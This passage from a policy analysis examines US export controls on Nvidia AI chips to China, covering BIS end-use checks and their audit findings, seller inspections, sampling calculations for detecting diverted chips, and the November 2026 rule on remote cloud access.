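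Training DeepSeek-V3 on a single server with eight H800s would have taken about 40 years, but a comparable server can run the finished model. People who disagree about chip controls tend to differ on which of these facts they emphasize.

Nvidia treats the small number of chips in the notices as a reason not to worry. It says the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" is silly, that China has more than enough chips of its own for military purposes, and that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. The last figure is relevant to training the largest models but much less relevant to using them. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, says one eight-chip server is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for cyber operations or for developing autonomous weapons. If he is right, it is doubtful that any chip control could stop such work, because eight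 chips are easy to find in a country with hundreds of thousands.

Costello found failed tenders and supplier shortages in the PLA's purchasing records after the 2022 and 2023 controls, and estimates that the military took about a year to adapt. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, says the PLA asks for Nvidia chips partly because Huawei's are too scarce. So controls seem to have delayed some military buyers, even if they did not stop them. The patent filings suggest that military researchers have trained models on restricted chips, although Nvidia has argued that these chips would be no good for military work without its support and software.

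McFaul and Bresnick argue that because commercial companies develop China's best models and the PLA adopts them, limiting the companies' total computing power should eventually limit the PLA too, without anyone having to find out what any particular chip was used for. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, described the aim in similar terms in Reuters' *China’s Military and Government Acquire Nvidia Chips Despite U.S. Ban* (2024). He thought watertight controls on something so small were unrealistic, but said controls could make large clusters harder to build. Chinese developers have depended on foreign chips. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cites Epoch AI research showing that more than 90 percent of 130 language models released in China from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

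This argument is weaker for V3. If a couple of thousand chips can train such a model in two months, a limit on China's total number of chips would have to be extremely tight to prevent another one, and no limit can undo the release of weights already published. The argument is stronger for future models that need far more computing power, provided that the military gains much from having the newest. It may gain little in translation or paperwork, where an older model is good enough. In cyberattacks the gain could be large, since a better model may find a flaw that an older one misses.

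Limiting total chip sales also means refusing many buyers who will never do military work, which the case-by-case licensing of H200s tries to avoid. The limit also has to withstand smuggling, which already supplies about a third of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess from their documents how much the PLA uses American chips. Their case for a limit depends less on the extent of that use than on how much a chip shortage would hold back companies like DeepSeek.

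## What inspections and audits after the sale can find

Unlike a limit on total sales, a policy of selling only to approved buyers works only if somebody can check on them afterwards. The most direct way is to visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 such visits, which it calls end-use checks, in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Fifty-four were pre-license checks, which establish before shipment whether a buyer is genuine. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, in which an officer looks for the delivered goods and asks how the buyer is using them. The total covers all kinds of dual-use goods, so only some of the visits concerned AI chips.

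### From a shipping record to a rating

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which reviewed controls on Russia and Belarus, describes how a check works. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments and proposes which ones to check. The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the US embassy helps arrange a date. An export control officer, usually one stationed in the region, visits the site, collects evidence and writes a trip report that recommends a rating. A supervisor makes the final decision.

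A "favorable" rating means the buyer is complying with the rules, and BIS takes no further action. If the officer finds signs of diversion or unauthorized use, the rating is "unfavorable", and the specialist opens an investigative lead. If the officer cannot find the company or the goods, or cannot get in, the rating is "unverified". Either an unfavorable or an unverified rating should put the company on an internal Watch List, which triggers extra screening when the company next appears in a license application. BIS may also put an unverified company on its public Unverified List, which bars sellers from using license exceptions for that company.

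Under a separate policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company to the Entity List. This is a serious threat to a manufacturer that will need American parts for years, but a front company that has already resold its servers has little to lose. Advance notice of a check also gives such a company time to stage the inspection, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

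### Officers, money and unfinished checks

Officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the 2025 visits, or roughly 1,620. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That is about 135 visits each over the year, or two to three a week.

BIS has since grown. Its enforcement unit's budget rose from $87 million in 2025 to $122 million, and Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to raise it to $301 million and to pay for 65 enforcement officials overseas instead of 25. Peters (2026), who heads the unit, described its resources as "spread thin" in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*, the bill would give BIS as a whole $450 million, the full amount it requested and nearly double its 2026 budget.

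More officers will not help much if BIS loses track of the checks it has already ordered. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reviewed 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. Ninety-nine were still open, and BIS had never carried out 23 of those. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS management learned about the backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, specialists had not put companies with bad results on the Watch List, so those companies could have applied for their next license without extra scrutiny.

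The audit reports that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports to China and Hong Kong each year, but the share is far below 1 percent. In 2023, the busiest of the five years, BIS selected 238 of 1.9 million exports, or about one in 8,000. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, pose little risk. That objection is fair, and the share for AI chips may be much higher. But these figures cover only exports to China and Hong Kong, and most known smuggling schemes began with sales to companies in Southeast Asia or the United States.

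According to the Russia audit, 132 of the 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 ended in an unfavorable or unverified rating. BIS cites this rate of almost 20 percent as evidence that the checks work, and it does show that officers find problems. However, specialists picked those companies because something looked risky, so the rate doesn't apply to buyers in general. It also excludes any company that fooled the officer.

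The auditors examined 157 of these checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system. For seven, the specialists could not even find the trip report. Anyone who later reopened such a file could not tell whether the officer had tested the goods or only read their labels. The specialists also had no common method for choosing targets. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Both intervals are long compared with the weeks in which the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved AI servers to China.

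Some of the people who make the visits do not work for BIS. Staff of the International Trade Administration, an agency that promotes American exports, do some of the checks on exported firearms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2025 that without guidance for these staff, BIS could not be reasonably sure that they were qualified and impartial. In another report that year, GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, although its funding had roughly doubled since 2013.

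### Inspections by the seller

Sellers also inspect their customers, sometimes at the government's request. In late 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia asked Dell and Super Micro to make spot checks in Southeast Asia. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information that they had gotten past Super Micro's recent inspections, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Some customers had copied the serial numbers of the servers they bought onto other machines. Some smugglers had also changed the serial numbers in the server's operating system, which would deceive an inspector who checked there instead of on the label.

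Local salespeople often make the seller's inspection visits, and they may lose a commission if they report missing servers. Someone sent from headquarters would have no commission at stake, but the seller would still have an interest in the customer's next order.

In July 2026 Nvidia sent staff to customers' data centers at the White House's urging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. According to Telepolis.pl's *NVIDIA mówi dość. Gigant zaczyna walkę z przemytem*, they also read contracts and interviewed end users, and the number of approved buyers reportedly fell by more than half. The interviews were an improvement because a tenant can contradict the operator's account. But the same month, Taiwanese authorities detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying business documents. The smuggling case that Taiwanese prosecutors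 brought in August involved a trading firm with approved status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

Even an honest inspection can be hard to interpret, as Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed show. More than half of the 136,000 GPUs that Megaspeed had imported by November 2025 were Blackwells, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in its data centers, according to a summary of news reports on MEXC's website. An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, US officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Boxed chips may be in storage until a building is finished or until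 they can be shipped to China, and an inspector would have to come back later to find out which.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would continue its inspections, appoint a chief compliance officer and require cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of chips. Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026) reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Nvidia has said that tens of millions of its GPUs are in service in approved countries, so the software probably covered less than 1 percent of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published earlier that month, reports that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

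### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector does not need to see every chip. Suppose that a share d of a buyer's chips is missing. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − d, and if the inspector picks n chips, all of them are present with probability (1 − d)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − d)^n

If a tenth of the chips are missing, 22 random checks have a 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90 percent, chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only one in a hundred is missing, the same chance takes about 230 checks. The size of the data center hardly matters, so 22 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 2,000. One officer could therefore check a Chinese internet company with 10,000 licensed H200s fairly thoroughly, if the company and the Chinese government let the officer in.

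Sampling is much less effective for finding dishonest buyers among many honest ones. If one in a hundred of the 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong during the five years covered by the inspector general had been diverted, 642 random checks would almost certainly have found at least one diverted export, but would have missed nearly all of the roughly 93,000 others. Catching one dishonest buyer also reveals little about other buyers, whereas one missing chip is a reason to examine the rest of a buyer's fleet.

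The formula also assumes that each pick is independent. AI chips usually come eight to a server, and smugglers move whole servers, so an inspector who looks at 22 chips in three servers has made only three independent checks. The chance of catching a 10 percent gap is then 27 percent.

Inspectors must also pick chips at random from a complete list of those that should be at the site. If the operator chooses which racks to show, it can hide missing chips. BIS often has no such list, because its records cover what sellers have shipped to a site over the years, not what should be there now. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs, although BIS does require them from data centers in a pre-approval program.

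A chip on an inspector's list may be missing from the site because it failed and was replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips each year because of faults. If the list were a year out of date, checking 230 chips would turn up at least one such replacement about 65 percent of the time, even if no chips had been diverted. Inspectors who want to detect a shortfall as small as 1 percent therefore also need the repair records.

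Replicas do the most damage to the calculation. If the inspector recognizes a replica with probability r, and a replica stands in for every missing chip, the chance of finding a gap becomes

P = 1 − (1 − d × r)^n

If replicas have replaced a tenth of the chips and an inspector has a one-in-ten chance (r) of recognizing each replica checked, 22 checks will find a replica only 20 percent of the time. That figure is too high if all the replicas come from one batch, because an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the others. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the inspector can tell this batch from genuine chips, 22 checks will succeed 9 percent of the time, and more checks cannot raise that above 10 percent. When smugglers have moved genuine labels onto the replicas, an inspector who only reads labels will find nothing. Testing a few servers properly is better than reading hundreds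 of serial numbers.

### Ten methods compared

The table lists the ten verification methods that Avellar and Grunewald rated for effectiveness. A "high" rating means even a well-funded, state-linked buyer would struggle to evade the method. A sophisticated buyer could get around a method rated "medium", and a moderately resourced one could defeat a "low" method alone.

| Method | What it checks | Rating | Who would do the work | Main weakness |
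|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Low | BIS, exporter or accredited auditor | Forged papers |
| Site visits | Location | High | BIS or accredited auditor | Cost, staged equipment |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Location | Medium | BIS or accredited auditor | Synthetic video |
| Directed video walkthroughs | Location | Medium | BIS or accredited auditor | Staging by the operator's staff |
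| Random return requests | Location | High | BIS or accredited auditor, with the chip's owner | No registry of chips exists yet |
| Signal-delay checks | Location | High | Chipmaker, with exporters or owners | No reading until the chip is running |
| Enhanced KYC checks | User | Medium | Exporter or accredited auditor | Incomplete ownership data |
| Audits of KYC checks | User | Medium | Accredited auditor, then BIS | Exporters may leave customers out |
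| Line-of-business checks | Use | Low | Accredited auditor | Plausible front companies |
| Audits of rented capacity | Use | Medium | Cloud provider, reporting to BIS or an auditor | Customers can split work among providers |

Avellar and Grunewald have a stricter kind of site visit in mind than those in the Super Micro case, which make the "high" rating for site visits seem generous. One defendant in that case allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm, so they want the company to name its representatives in advance and the inspector to check their credentials on arrival. They also want inspectors to look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. The strongest test they suggest is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Neither a plastic replica nor a cheaper server with a copied serial number can pass this test.

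Video lets auditors inspect a site without travelling to it. Fixed cameras can monitor a server room continuously, as they do at some nuclear sites. In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor tells them where to go, which rack to open and what code to hold up to the lens. These unplanned requests make it hard to pass off a recording as live, but AI-generated video produced in real time could make them less reliable. The operator's staff also handle the equipment, so the auditor can't feel whether a server is warm or try a different cable.

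Random return requests avoid that problem by bringing the chip to the inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The sampling formula applies here too, so if a tenth of a buyer's chips are in China, 22 requests have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one. A smuggler could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within the deadline, but has usually sold it by then and would have to persuade the new owner to take it out of a working server. Embassy staff would need training to spot swapped serial numbers and replicas, as well as secure storage for the expensive chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

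The methods for checking users rely more on paperwork. In a KYC audit, an outside reviewer checks whether the exporter investigated its customers properly, for instance by tracing their owners and resolving any red flags. A diligent exporter can pass such an audit and still have sold to a well-disguised front company. Exporters would have to report customers who buy more than a set number of chips. A careless or dishonest exporter could leave some out, but BIS could catch many omissions by comparing the reports with shipment records.

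A line-of-business check compares a customer's stated use with its public records. It can establish only that the stated use is plausible. It would flag a small biology laboratory that wanted an enormous amount of computing power, but not Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works on both aircraft and missiles. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the check to large customers to save effort, but they acknowledge that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power.

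Audits of rented capacity rate higher, though still below the best methods for determining location. They measure how much computing a customer has received, but not what the customer computed.

### Private auditors

Accredited auditors appear in most rows of the table, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Avellar and Grunewald outline an arrangement in which BIS would approve private firms and require some exporters or buyers to use them. An auditor would collect the license, inventory and floor plan, then visit the site, check a sample of chips and take photographs stamped with the time and place. The auditor would submit a report in a standard format to an online BIS platform, and officials would concentrate on the cases that looked risky. This would let BIS check many more sites without hiring hundreds of officers, and a local firm may understand company registers that an officer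 covering several countries does not.

The main objection to these audits is that the audited company would probably pay for them. If it can also choose the auditor, the auditor risks losing a client by reporting missing chips, and so has the same conflict of interest as the salesperson. The testing laboratories in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales could face the same problem, because they would risk losing their fees if the seller can take its business elsewhere.

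BIS could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund that companies pay into. It could also repeat a random sample of audits. If it repeated one in ten, an auditor who falsified 22 reports would have about a 90 percent chance of having at least one re-examined. Losing accreditation as a result could cost the auditor far more than any one client was worth. Both remedies would need BIS staff, but many fewer than if BIS did all the inspections itself.

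In a June 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether Nvidia's audit committee had used external auditors to evaluate the company's compliance with export controls (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). An outside audit of Nvidia's own procedures would be easier to arrange than audits of its customers' customers. BIS can make an inspection a condition of a license, but most sales in the smuggling cases needed no license, so BIS would first have to find another way to require those buyers to admit an auditor.

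### Malaysia's disclosure plan

The country where the chips are located can impose requirements that BIS cannot. Malaysia has required permits for exports of high-performance American AI chips since July 2025, with at least 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. Companies planning to build one would have to disclose its operator, location and the number of GPUs they were bringing in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

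Operators would also have to report their electricity use. They would have to declare only those GPUs subject to US export controls, and the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

A site's electricity use can reveal a large gap between the number of chips declared and the number running, but not a small one. An H100 in a typical AI server is rated at 700 watts, so 10,000 of them could draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the equipment. If a site that declared 10,000 H100s drew only 1 megawatt for months, most of them would have to be idle, in storage or removed. If it drew half a megawatt less than expected, about 700 chips might be missing, or customers might have used the chips less that month. A B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, so the regulator would also need to know which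 chips were installed. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* concludes that reliable verification would need physical audits or some way of tracking individual chips.

The minister has not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors. Serial numbers would be especially useful because they could give BIS the current inventory it needs for random sampling, and Johari has said Malaysia is willing to share information about facilities with American officials on request. A separate proposal would make data centers pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it, which would make it more expensive to pretend that a large data center was operating.

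Tom's Hardware also reports that Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. A few days later, he said Malaysia had not yet received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He may have heard allegations but not seen proof. A register of imports would help settle such cases, because an operator that had declared 5,000 chips would have to produce them or show an export permit.

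The register would reveal less about who was using the chips. In late November the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. Many operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and some provide only the building, power and cooling for computers owned by others. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that these operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power.

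## Renting computing power instead of buying chips

A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy an Nvidia B200 may still be able to use one. Its engineers open an account with a data center operator in Malaysia, send their program and data over the internet, and pay for the time their job runs on the operator's servers. The chips stay in the data center, and the engineers download the results, which may be the weights of a new model.

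According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the US position for nearly twenty years was that providing cloud computing power is not an export. Export controls cover goods, software and technology. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's advice that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The advice is correct about what crosses the border, but companies buy AI chips for the computation. A tenant therefore gets most of what an owner gets, except the right to resell the chip and the certainty of keeping it.

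### What Chinese companies rent abroad

Most of the known renting takes place in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of its data center capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026) puts the total capacity in operation at 2,632 megawatts of electrical power, so the Chinese share would be about 1,700 megawatts, or nearer 1,100 if S&P's percentage applies only to buildings shared by several tenants.

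Neither figure counts chips, because some of these halls hold ordinary servers and a lease on space and power does not show who owns the machines inside. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026, and about a third of the part suitable for training the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In April ChinaTalk had put the overall share at more than a third, but it lowered the figure after building a new model of China's supply. Such a large change in seven months suggests that both numbers are rough, and ChinaTalk calls them illustrative.

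Three data centers in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This concentration makes the largest sites easy to find, though a count like this probably misses small operators.

In the best-known accusation about a particular tenant, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said on July 22, 2026, that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used servers in Thailand containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, "likely to train its AI models". He stated the user and the country as fact, but the use only as likely. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring such servers itself. Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day, according to Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot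 AI of stealing US technology*. The difference between the two accusations matters legally because a Chinese company needed a license to acquire the servers, but most people in the industry believed that it needed none to rent them. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Albright Stonebridge told Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, that companies in Southeast Asia could buy the chips legally and rent them out to Chinese firms.

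Renting also happens inside China. Bloomberg reported in November that Moonshot had signed a deal there to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are genuine, somebody else brought the chips into the country, and tracing the servers to their owner would not identify the user.

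### Proposals to identify the tenant

In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks on anyone renting enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. They argued that controls on renting could be more precise than controls on sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time.

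In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. The rule was still a draft a year later, when Harrell (2025) listed it in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* among US measures aimed at Chinese technology. It would have covered American providers and their resellers, so an independent Malaysian operator would have had no duty to check its customers.

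On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips, and expects the Act to require more customer checks. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule in November.

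### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of all the chips involved. The companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Chinese companies are the most affected. No license exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case without saying what factors it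 will weigh.

The threshold counts all such customers together, both at a single site and across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share work over a network as a single pool. An operator therefore cannot stay below the limit by dividing one pool of chips among five buildings, but a tenant could still rent from five unconnected operators. This would slow down training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would matter much less for a company that only wanted to run a finished model for many users.

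An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). With newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s. The 32 servers in the disputed Moonshot documents would be over the limit if they were abroad and held the usual eight chips each. Running 758 H100s takes about one megawatt before cooling, a tiny fraction of Johor's capacity.

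### How much a tenant can do below the threshold

At its peak an H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and 40 percent of the peak is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so 758 chips would perform

758 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek's V3, the model from which the company made R1, is a useful comparison. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

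6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

At that rate, 758 H100s would need about 127 days. DeepSeek's own figure of 2.788 million chip-hours gives 153 days, since the H800s it used calculate as fast as H100s. A Chinese tenant could therefore repeat V3's training in four or five months without the operator reaching the threshold, provided no other Chinese company was renting there.

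The threshold is much more restrictive for larger models. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, required 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take 758 H100s about four years. This threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import in a year without a license. The threshold should impede a Chinese company that wants to compete with the best American models, but it would not have prevented the training of the kind of model that the PLA was asking for in 2025.

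The limit hardly affects small military users, because a single eight-chip server can adapt an existing model and uses about 1 percent of the allowance. BIS would need other grounds to object to such a tenant, and the operator would first have to recognize the tenant as a military user.

### New tenants and customers' customers

The rule's most important change applies after delivery. If an operator buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that requires a license. The operator is responsible even if it had no part in importing the chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the seller must tell each recipient in advance that such a change requires a license and that whoever makes the change must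 obtain it.

The license requirement can also cover indirect customers. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners might rent 2,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the supplier needs a license if it has reason to know of the arrangement. The same applies if the start-up provides the Shanghai company with models it did not train to order. The supplier's account records would list only the start-up, so the supplier would have to ask what the work was for and who would receive it.

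BIS also expects the seller to obtain information about the data center's own customer checks, including whether companies or individuals from the listed countries own or control any of the tenants, directly or indirectly. If the data center refuses or is unable to answer, BIS presumes that the seller has "knowledge" unless the seller resolves the problem before going ahead. The older guidance put no such burden on a seller who saw no red flags. An operator that cites a confidentiality agreement with its tenants now creates a red flag, which gives it a strong commercial reason to rewrite the agreement.

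This should help with ownership, which outsiders can check against company registers. But the seller still gets its information from the operator at the time of sale. It won't have comparable information about tenants who arrive a year later unless it keeps asking or the operator returns to buy more chips.

BIS relies on that need in dealing with data centers that already had large Chinese tenants. These data centers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand or replace its chips every few years, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants. ChinaTalk points out that BIS has become much slower at processing licenses, and the rule is expected to add about a hundred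 applications a year.

### Licenses for five more countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Holland & Knight also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. If the rule had been in force in 2024, Super Micro's buyer in Bangkok would have needed a license for its servers, and BIS could have asked about the buyer's missing data center before the servers shipped.

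Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this part if the supplier reports the sales each month. The reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Over time, these reports could give BIS a fairly complete list of what American companies have installed in the five countries, which an inspector could take to the site. The list would not include serial numbers unless BIS asked for them separately.

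The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The department has an incentive to keep the Malaysian government cooperative, since American officials cannot enter a Johor data center on their own authority.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

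An operator needs no license for computing power that it provides exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", as long as BIS receives a report of the arrangement. Such systems choose the next video in an app or suggest products in an online shop. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

The exemption could cover much of the computing power in Johor. DayOne, which runs the two largest of the sites that ChinaTalk discusses, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company it describes as having "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance does need recommendation systems on a vast scale, but it also develops language models. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticized the H200 approvals, said the exemption could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if it is read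 broadly.

The exemption depends on what the chips are computing, which is harder to check than how much computing a tenant rents or who owns the tenant, the criteria in the rest of the rule. The same servers could rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. An operator can observe some features of the work from outside, such as its power use and network traffic, but to confirm that the chips are used "exclusively" for exempt work, it would have to rule out any other use for the whole lease. Until BIS says what evidence it will accept, the exemption depends mainly on how the tenant describes its own work.

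### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS has long restricted sales according to what the buyer will do with the goods, so requiring a license for a new shipment to a data center with large Chinese tenants is fairly conventional. BIS has a weaker case for requiring one when a chip has been in Malaysia for two years, belongs to a Malaysian company and stays in its rack while one tenant replaces another. Its case is supported by the regulations, which define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. But under that interpretation, the arrival of almost any new cloud tenant might have counted as a transfer, and BIS had told the industry that its rules did not cover providing computing power.

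WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access. That support does not settle the question, since an agency can also back a bill to remove doubt about a power it already has, but an operator challenging the rule would certainly cite it. WilmerHale also finds that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licenses would lift.

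Even if the rule survived, the Act would still matter, because the rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. A Chinese company can therefore rent any number of chips inside the United States without triggering it. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this, but redefining a transfer within a foreign country seems unlikely to cover chips that never left the United States.

The other dispute is over whether some past exports needed a license. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. BIS now says that this requirement always covered exports to a third country on behalf of a Chinese company, for instance when that company would remotely use more than 50 percent of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

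The interpretation is plausible for a data center that an operator built and equipped to one Chinese customer's order, since the chips really were "for" that customer. It is much less convincing for a tenant that took 51 percent of a general-purpose site. Nobody could have worked out a 50 percent limit from the word "for", and National Law Review's *Toaster* article ridicules the claim that the ban had always existed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

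If BIS is right, some of the Johor leases broke the law from the beginning. Supplying the Thai servers that Moonshot allegedly used may also have been illegal, depending on how much of the site Moonshot rented. Criminal charges would be difficult because prosecutors would have to prove that a supplier acted willfully, and the supplier could cite BIS's own advice about cloud computing. Civil penalties are easier to impose. Many operators may report nothing and wait for a court to decide, so the number of self-disclosures won't reliably show how common these arrangements were.

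Nvidia had adopted a similar limit shortly before BIS announced the rule. In early November, it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. But an operator with 10,000 H100s could follow that instruction and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that triggers a license under the new rule.

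### Auditing rented capacity

Cloud providers already measure what they rent out, because they bill for it. An audit can use those records to check whether a provider has reported all its customers. It counts chip-hours, each equal to one chip for one hour. A site with 2,000 H100s has 1.44 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If it billed for 1.1 million and logged 100,000 as idle time and repairs, 240,000 are unaccounted for. That is equivalent to about 333 chips running all month for an unreported customer. The site's electricity use offers a separate check.

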